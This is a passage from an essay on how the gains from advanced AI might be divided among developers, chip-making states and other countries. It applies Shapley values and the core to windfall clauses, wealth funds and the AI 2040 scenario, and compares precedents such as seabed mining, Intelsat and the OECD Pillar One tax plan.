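Now suppose that the winner must donate two thirds of its prize, and that a donated dollar is worth 75% as much to either company as a kept dollar is to the winner. Winning matters less, so the companies take more care. In this example, the winner chooses full safety. Even after the donation, its payoff rises to 0.83 and the loser's rises to 0.67.

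The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would have much less effect. If the winner donated 10% of its prize, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise only from 40% to 43%. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would have no reason to sign, because the two-thirds donation would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.83. In the model, a leader therefore has a selfish reason to share only when the race is dangerous.

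Bova and colleagues make the clause binding only if every competitor signs. A company that refuses then can't benefit from the others' restraint, much as one departure ends all cooperation under the gamma assumption. They find that companies rarely want to withdraw during the race, after they learn who is ahead. But this finding doesn't cover a winner that refuses to pay, and they acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning raised a similar objection to promises to share windfall profits.

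More recent proposals build on the idea. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes taking the windfall clause "off the shelf" and adding a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on large AI data centres, which could start immediately. At $3, a data centre that used a gigawatt all year would pay about $26 million. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share AI wealth, argues for a global dividend.

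### Benefits for states that cooperate

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues write that calls for international benefit sharing usually have at least one of three motives. One is economic growth in poorer countries, where most of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty live. This is a reason to pay according to need, even if the recipients add nothing to any coalition. Another is technological self-determination, meaning that countries can shape the AI they depend on. Giving C computing power, data and training would raise what it can earn without A, as in the earlier example where C learns to train models.

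The remaining motive is geopolitical, and it comes closest to rewarding contributions. A leading AI state might offer benefits to countries that enforce its export controls, protect its companies' data or accept common safety standards. Dennis and colleagues don't set a share for any of these purposes. They warn that powerful states could also use benefits to coerce weaker ones, and that sharing may be redundant if markets would spread the benefits anyway. In that case, C would get something without an agreement, so its outside option would be higher than the 0 in the running example.

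Cullen O'Keefe, the windfall proposal's lead author, developed the strategic version in his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*. Under this plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that might otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. As with access to AI models in the climate example, a country would receive the benefits for joining and lose them if it left.

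A strategic offer only has to be better than the recipient's alternative. If a country could gain 3 by ignoring the safety rules, access worth slightly more than 3 would be enough to secure its cooperation, even if that cooperation were worth 20 to everyone else. The Shapley value would give the country some of that 20. A leader that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers has no reason to share it, and would choose the division in the core that suits the leader best.

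### Shares in a joint project

In his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a model in which private companies build advanced AI under government regulation and people and governments around the world can buy shares. This divides profits in proportion to capital, so it rewards only contributions of money and gives nothing to a country that has none to invest.

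How much foreign investors gain depends on the price they pay. If everyone expects a project to earn 100, C should pay about 20 for a fifth of it and get 20 back. The gain would go to the founders and early investors who sold the shares. If investors thought the project had only a 10% chance of success, C could buy the same fifth for about 2 and would receive 20 if it succeeded. Open investment therefore spreads the gains most widely if foreigners buy before the market expects transformative AI. Governments could also give shares away or sell them cheaply, but they would then need another rule to decide who gets them.

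Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for a joint AI project. Intelsat came to base its members' ownership shares on how much they used its satellites. The same rule for AI would favour countries with many customers, and rich countries over poor ones with the same population. Like the population formula in southern Sweden, it has the advantage that everyone can check the numbers.

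### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* presents the deal as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the scenario, the American government charges fees for permits to use computing power and robots, and gives most of the money to American adults. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that this "citizen's dividend" starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches $1 million in 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives different figures, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. According to Benzinga, the United States also pays about 4 billion adults in other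 countries, and their average payment reaches $10,000 a year by 2035. It excludes China because China has its own AI boom.

By Benzinga's figures, an American would get 100 times as much as a foreigner. With about 270 million American adults, the United States would pay $270 trillion at home and $40 trillion abroad in 2035. Foreigners would make up 94% of the recipients but get 13% of the money. According to a comment on *Job-Less Utopia*, the foreign dividend is smaller only to make the scenario plausible. If so, the 13% reflects a guess about what Americans would accept. This is closer to the reasoning behind the core than to a view of what foreigners deserve.

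Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten says that this isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI, which makes them almost null players. Countries that host data centres have more to offer. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 explains that China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia, so that each side's centres would be vulnerable to the other if the deal collapsed. Canada and Mongolia receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy for hosting them.

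The deal would also change what the parties could earn by leaving. Either superpower could lose much of its computing power if it left, which works like a penalty for leaving. The requirement to publish research would make developers easier to replace. If several became interchangeable, they would get nothing in the core, even without a tax on their profits. That gives the leading companies a reason to oppose the plan, as the AI Futures Project expects them to.

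Disputes are harder to settle. In the scenario, governments ban training methods that a majority of nations consider unsafe, with each nation "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should limit the use of power, not just inform it, and that neither superpower would want to sign without knowing how they would resolve disagreements. The plan's side replies that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo, and invites proposals for a better one. The Shapley value can measure power in a vote once the voting rules are fixed, but here the parties would first have to agree on those rules.

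### Public wealth funds

By June 2026, American politicians of both parties and the heads of several AI companies agreed that something had to be done to spread the gains from AI but disagreed about how, according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 20*. Senator Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a seven-member commission would run the fund, make direct payments to the public, and gain voting rights and board seats in the companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs.

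Sanders's office describes it as a $7 trillion fund, or about $20,000 per American. Norway's oil fund, one of the best-known models for such schemes, holds more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

The bill was still a proposal in late August, when a Congressional Research Service report warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. President Trump has also discussed public stakes in AI companies, but had published no details as of July.

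OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a more gradual version in 2021. *OpenAI industrial policy* describes it as an annual tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, paid in shares to a fund, which Altman thought could provide about $13,500 a year per adult. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28 years. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund does not specify a rate.

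People might prefer the security of owning shares to payments funded by an annual tax on profits. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that payments to people who no longer produce anything could last indefinitely if those who pay them punish anyone who cheats, but recipients would then depend on a bargain among the wealthy. However, Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that public ownership would give the government both major control over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. Zuckerman similarly suggests that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

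These schemes mostly leave foreigners out. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* likewise calls for an "AI Homestead" policy that would help Americans own part of the AI economy. In the running example, Sanders's levy would only move money within A. If A received its Shapley value of 56, the developer and the American public would get 28 each, and C would still get 8. The developer might leave if it could earn more than 28 abroad, but the home state would have a strong reason to stop it.

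### A fixed levy compared with the three rules

Suppose instead that an agreement gives C a fixed percentage of everything the three parties earn. In the original example, a share of 8% would give C its Shapley value of 8. If A and B split the remaining 92 equally, each would get 46. Without C, they could get 48 each, so both would rather leave the agreement.

In general, if A and B split their money in the same proportion inside and outside the agreement, both would rather leave when the levy is higher than

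1 − v(A and B)/v(N).

This is the most that C could get in the core, as a fraction of the total. The table shows how it changes if A and B become less productive without C, or if the three together become more productive. A and C can still earn 40 in each case.

| Total for all three | A and B without C | C, 8% levy | C, Shapley value | C, nucleolus | C, most in the core | Highest levy A and B would accept |
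|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 80 | 8 | 13.3 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 160 | 96 | 12.8 | 28 | 32 | 64 | 40% |

A levy of 8% is too high for A and B in the first case and much lower than they would accept in the last. The levy is simple because it ignores what each group could do alone, but this also means it can't adjust when C becomes more or less important. A levy of 50% for C, the rate Sanders proposes for Americans, would be in the core only if the three could earn at least twice as much together as A and B could without C.

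Most proposals would charge AI developers but not chip makers. If A and B each earned 50 within the agreement and only A paid the levy, A would still leave at any rate above 4%, but C would get at most 2. B would keep the other 2 that it earned by cooperating with C. A levy on developers therefore raises less than the core allows unless chip makers also contribute.

The result changes if A owes the levy wherever it earns its profits. At a rate of 50%, A would keep 25 of its 50 inside the agreement and 24 of the 48 it could earn without C. A could no longer avoid the levy by leaving C out, so it would stay in the agreement as long as the rate was below 100%. The windfall clause has this advantage because it applies to a company's profits regardless of its partners. But the clause would have to remain enforceable after the company became rich.

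Signing early would make the levy easier to agree on. If each party thought it was equally likely to end up as A, B or C, it would expect 33.3 from an agreement among all three, whatever the levy, and 32 if the eventual A and B left C out, so all three would prefer the full agreement. Once A knew its position, it would again want to leave if the levy were above 4% and leaving ended it. In 2026 the leading developers and their governments already have a fairly good idea of their positions.

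## Whether powerful states and developers would accept

Once a developer and its home state know they are ahead, they have three reasons to refuse a formula for sharing the gains. They can earn most of the gains without the countries they would be paying, nobody can force them to pay, and they value their lead over rivals as well as their income. If all three are true, they should reject any share that costs them more than the recipients' cooperation is worth to them, even if the division is fair.

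The first reason depends on which party is asking for a share. In the running example, the leading developer with its home state (A) and the chip-making bloc (B) can earn 96 of the 100 without the rest of the world (C). They would lose by paying C more than 4, but they would also lose by rejecting an agreement that paid C 3. A can't treat B this way, because it can earn at most 40 without B. B isn't really a single party. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over access to technology, security guarantees and industrial profits.

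The second reason applies mostly to states. No court can force a powerful state to sign a treaty. Other countries can tax a foreign company's local sales or keep it out of their markets, but this works only if the company's home state can't threaten something worse. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A large bloc of countries would be harder to intimidate.

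Developers are easier to compel than states, because their own governments can do it. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) describes how a US government order led to restrictions on some of Anthropic's models. A government that can do this could also make a developer share its profits, so the government's consent matters more than the developer's.

### Staying ahead of rivals

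The third reason is the subject of a long debate in international relations. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use its advantage against it. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap between them.

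Suppose a leader would earn 50 and its rival 40 without an agreement, and an agreement would add 20. If k is 1, the leader's utility without the agreement is 60, its earnings of 50 plus its lead of 10. If the leader gets 5 of the extra 20 and the rival gets 15, both end up with 55. The leader refuses because it would earn more but lose its lead, so its utility would fall to 55. With k at 1 for both sides, each needs at least a third of the gain to accept. With k at 4, each needs at least four ninths. The more they care about the gap, the closer this minimum gets to half, and an equal split leaves the gap unchanged.

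Caring about rank also breaks the assumption of transferable utility, which all three rules rely on in their usual form. If k is 1 and the leader pays its rival 1, the leader's utility falls by 3, because its income drops by 1 and its lead shrinks by 2. If it pays 1 to a country it doesn't regard as a rival, its utility falls by only 2, because its income and its lead each drop by 1. If a third country pays the rival, the leader loses utility without having paid anything. A coalition's worth is then no longer a single number, because it depends on how the members divide their money and on what outsiders receive. The more general version of the core, which uses sets of outcomes, can handle utility that transfers at different rates between players, but not the effect of one group's payments on everyone else.

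Snidal (1991) agreed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. For example, suppose each state values its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, and that cooperation between two states gives each of them a gain of 1 and the others nothing. With two states in total, the net benefit to each partner is 0. With three it is 0.5, and with eleven it is 0.9, because both partners gain relative to the states left out.

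The two sides continued the debate in an exchange with Robert Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. In Powell's earlier model, a state should worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack, and much less if fighting would do both too much harm.

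For AI, Snidal's result seems right about most countries, and Grieco's about the United States and China. The United States has little reason to fear that Kenya or Peru will overtake it, so it loses less by sharing with them than by sharing the same amount with a rival. Sharing might even help keep them away from Chinese suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing to become another form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose between the two sides.

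The United States and China would have to divide the lead in AI itself. Friedman argues that the concessions that would make the deal in *AI 2040* attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about the lead. According to Friedman, *AI 2040* puts the chance of such a deal at between 3% and 15%, and the chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

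### Minerals on the deep seabed

States have tried to share the gains from a new technology before. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share out the benefits.

The Convention fixed the payments in detail. Under the text that La'o Hamutuk, an organisation in Timor-Leste, has published, a mining company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Or it could pay a smaller charge of 2% and later 4%, plus a share of its net proceeds:

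| Part of the annual return on investment | Authority's share until the company recovers its costs | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 20% and above | 50% | 70% |

Suppose a mine cost 1,000 to develop and brings in net proceeds of 250 in one year, a return of 25%. The Authority would get 102.5 of this at first and 125 after the company had recovered its costs with interest. The company also had to divide the area it applied for into two parts of equal estimated value, and the Authority would choose one to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the Authority made the choice, the company had a reason to divide the area honestly.

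The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. In a statement on 9 July, President Reagan (1982) announced that the United States wouldn't sign, and noted that the countries that had opposed the text or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output. His objections included deterrents to mining, forced transfer of private technology, amendments that could bind the United States without its consent, and too weak a role in decisions. In January, he had asked for a role that reflected each state's interests and financial contributions. The minister Lord Belstead told the House of Lords that the British government also found the mining and technology provisions unacceptable (Hansard, 1982).

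Lower percentages alone would probably not have changed Reagan's mind. Bandow (1982), a former American representative to the negotiations, objected in a letter that the treaty "institutionalizes international income redistribution" and would set a precedent for other talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes a diary entry in which Reagan decided not to sign the treaty even without its mining provisions. The United States also gave up little by refusing. Reagan acknowledged that demand didn't yet justify commercial mining, and American officials could treat much of the rest of the Convention, including the navigation rules they liked, as customary law.

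In 1994 the other states rewrote the mining rules. Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) scrapped the payment schedule, the forced transfer of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Future payments were to be similar to those for mining on land. The agreement gave four of the 36 seats on the Authority's council to large consumers or importers of the minerals, including one for the world's largest economy if it wanted the seat. Any three of those four members can block a decision on a matter of substance. Proposals for dividing the money also go through a finance committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget have guaranteed places on the committee until the Authority can cover its own expenses.

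The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). Most rich countries then joined the Convention. The United States, which had demanded a larger role, did not join, despite the seat for the largest economy. President Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

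In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025) reports that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general replied that no state may exploit these minerals outside the Convention, even one that never ratified it, and the European Commission and China agreed. The order also called for a study of whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible, according to a White House fact sheet published by the American Presidency Project. The 1980 law had set up a revenue-sharing trust, but the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent notes that the tax meant to fund it has expired. In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule to shorten permit times (Gibson Dunn, *US Moves to Reduce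 Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*, 2026).

The Authority has been working on a mining code since 2014 but still has none. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) lists the sharing of benefits among the unresolved issues and says that the council will resume negotiations in March 2027. At its July meeting, the council also extended an exploration contract held by another subsidiary of The Metals Company. The company can therefore stay in the international system while it pursues an American permit for many of the same areas. It expected a decision on the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

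In the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, American claims and applications now cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining. Some overlap with areas reserved for developing countries (The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). The conference agreed on a formula for sharing profits 44 years ago, but nobody has begun commercial mining, so there are still no profits to share.

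### Satellites and ownership by use

Negotiations over satellites went much better. In 1964 the United States had the rockets and most of the technology for a worldwide communications system. But a call from New York to Paris needs a ground station in France, so the United States couldn't build the system alone.

Intelsat's founding agreement gave the American company Comsat 61% of the shares and guaranteed that it would keep a majority as other countries joined. Votes were proportional to shares, but Comsat needed the support of partners holding another 12.5% of the votes to decide important matters. The members signed before anyone had launched a commercial satellite, and agreed to renegotiate within a few years.

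Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. Members paid for new satellites, received revenue and voted according to their shares, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s. By then the United States no longer wanted to depend on Intelsat alone, and in 1984 it decided to allow private competitors.

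Intelsat's formula redistributed little, because countries that used the system more also paid for more of it. It also adjusted to changes in countries' bargaining positions without a new treaty. A country with few telephones gained a connection to the rest of the world but very little income. An AI agreement modelled on Intelsat would probably be easier for a country leading in AI to accept than one based on population, because it would redistribute less, but it would also do less for the poorest countries.

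### Taxing the most profitable companies

In 2021 more than 130 countries endorsed a plan negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to change where large multinationals pay tax. Part of it, known as Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profits a company earns from customers there, even if the company has no office there. It would apply to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. If R is a company's revenue and P its profit, the amount of profit to reallocate is

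0.25 × (P − 0.1R).

For example, an AI company with revenue of $400 billion and a profit of $160 billion would have $30 billion of its profit reallocated. A country with 5% of the company's sales could tax $1.5 billion of that, collecting $300 million at a 20% rate. The company's other host countries, often including its home state, would have to give up their claim to tax the same profit.

The plan gave the United States a veto. The treaty can take effect only if at least 30 countries, together holding at least 600 of 999 points, ratify it. Each country's points depend on how many of the affected companies have their headquarters there. The United States has 486 points, so all the other countries together have only 513. U.S. ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in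 the United States unless Congress adopted it, and the treaty hasn't taken effect.

The United States had supported Pillar One partly because it would have replaced the digital services taxes that several countries were introducing, which fell mainly on American companies. Once the United States used trade threats against those taxes, as it did with Canada, it had less to gain from a treaty. The OECD estimated in 2023 that the plan would raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year in extra tax worldwide, a modest sum compared with a windfall from transformative AI.

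### Pathogens and genetic data

Poorer countries have had more success when they could withhold something others needed. From early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework in which laboratories share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers together pay $28 million a year and promise some of their vaccines. Manufacturers need the viruses to make their products, everyone fears a flu pandemic, and the payments are small.

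The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of them as donations. But the members left the details to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until it is finished. The members missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

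In the autumn, negotiators still hadn't agreed on basic terms, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). In November, a Brazilian ambassador described considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex wouldn't bind it.

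The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the UN's biodiversity treaty, asks large companies that profit from genetic data in public databases to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but payment is voluntary. The first publicly announced contribution, in November 2025, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. The countries the genetic samples came from can't withhold data that is already public, much as C can't take back the text on which developers have trained their models.

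### What governments and developers have done about AI

The US government has taken shares of the gains by bargaining with one company at a time. In August 2025 it converted promised subsidies into a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Zuckerman adds that it has acquired significant holdings in GlobalFoundries, another chip maker, and in companies that mine rare earths or develop quantum computers. Also in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. When President Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there, the government's share was 25%. The companies gave up these revenue shares for permission that only the government could grant, so the shares resemble a veto player's demand within the core more than a payment based on contribution.

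Foreign countries have gained access in a similar way. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May and negotiated with governments individually. The United Arab Emirates, which has money and energy to offer, gained access to large numbers of chips and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose first members included Japan and South Korea. This looks like A and B forming their partnership first and later admitting parts of C on terms that suit A and B.

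Access on these terms can also end. Riso considers the order restricting Anthropic's models proof that Europe could lose access to advanced AI all at once. In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already open source. China would therefore still let people abroad use its AI, but would withhold some of what they need to run it independently. Wiaterek and Snoeij had expected governments to restrict sharing in this way, because AI has military as well as civilian uses.

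OpenAI made the best-known early promise by a developer in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, which gave the nonprofit's side some bargaining power.

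The two arrangements differ most when the gains are very large. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the investors put in 10 and faced the same cap of 1,000.

| Value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 |
| 1,351 | 351 | 351 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

The nonprofit's shares are worth more to it than the cap on investors' returns would have been if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but far less if OpenAI produces a windfall on the scale of transformative AI. OpenAI gave up the cap after such a windfall had become easier to imagine and while it needed more capital from investors, who disliked the cap.

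Some of the other pledges are personal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This could be a lot of money, but the founders choose who receives it, and the pledge doesn't cover what other shareholders earn.

### When powerful parties have agreed

The table compares the international cases. The last column gives the response of the leading state or companies.

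| Case | Leader needed the others | Shared danger | Agreed before the gains arrived | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining, 1982 | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Seabed mining, 1994 | No | No | Yes | Signed, never ratified |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted |
| Flu viruses, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Accepted |
| Pillar One, 2021 | Partly | No | No | Supported, then withdrew |
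| Cali Fund, 2025 | No | No | No | Almost no payments at first |

The leader accepted both times it needed something the others could withhold. The sample is small and the cases differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the theory of the core. For AI, it suggests that chip-making countries and large markets can expect a share, while countries with little to withhold will depend on goodwill.

Powerful states and companies also accepted a division more readily when their shares were close to their bargaining strength. Comsat, the American member, kept most of Intelsat at first. The United States got 10% of Intel because it could have refused the money, and 15% of revenue from some chip sales because it could have refused the export licence. The 1982 seabed rules instead gave a large majority of countries control over a few countries' companies and technology. The 1994 revision corrected much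 of this, but the US Senate still didn't approve it, so giving a leader more power isn't always enough to win its acceptance.

Small payments made the flu agreement easier to accept, but the Cali Fund asks for only 1% of profits and has struggled to collect it. Small payments seem to help only when they also secure something the payer would otherwise lose.

The effect of shared danger is harder to judge. It probably helped with flu, yet the Covid pandemic killed millions of people and countries still couldn't finish an annex in the years that followed. Fear of a disaster gives everyone a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't settle how to divide the burden. An AI accident might start negotiations sooner, though each party would still try to shift the burden to the others.

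Early signing has the most mixed record. It worked for Intelsat, where the parties knew they would renegotiate within a few years. In the seabed case, the parties negotiated long before any mining, but the United States already knew its companies were among the likely miners, so it wasn't choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. OpenAI also promised its cap early, but later persuaded those who could have enforced it to accept something else. An early promise is worth more if the recipients themselves can enforce it.

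### A formula as a focal point

Supporters of formulas can reply that a rule can be useful without being binding. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Nothing forces anyone to go there, but each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such conspicuous choices focal points and argued that bargainers use them too.

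This could help where the parties agree that they should cooperate but disagree on the terms. In the running example, every division in the core is stable, and B could get anything from 0 to 60. The longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms, so the prospect of a durable deal can delay it. Ramakrishnan reports that some delegations in the pathogen talks saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A formula that everyone recognised as reasonable might shorten such a dispute.

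The seabed negotiations offer some support for this. In the late 1970s, delegates argued over payments without knowing what mines would earn. A computer model of mining costs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave both sides figures they could use and helped them agree on the financial terms in the Convention. But Reagan's objections to the rest of the mining rules led to the 1994 agreement, which deleted those terms.

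A simple numerical target can last for decades even if nobody can enforce it. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and campaigners and governments still use it. In 2024 the main donors gave an average of 0.33%, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target. Some governments might have given less without it, but it hasn't brought most of them close to 0.7%.

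The Shapley value and the nucleolus stand out less than a round number. The parties must agree on the table of worths before they can calculate either, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute an entry or propose the other rule. Population shares prevailed in southern Sweden because everyone could check them, and people in bargaining experiments often settled on equal division. If a focal point emerges for AI, it will more likely be a round percentage or an equal payment per person.

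The rules could still help the parties choose that number. If the table showed that A and B would leave rather than pay a levy above 4%, a campaign for 3% would have a better chance than one for 10%, and both sides could see what C would have to offer to make 10% acceptable.
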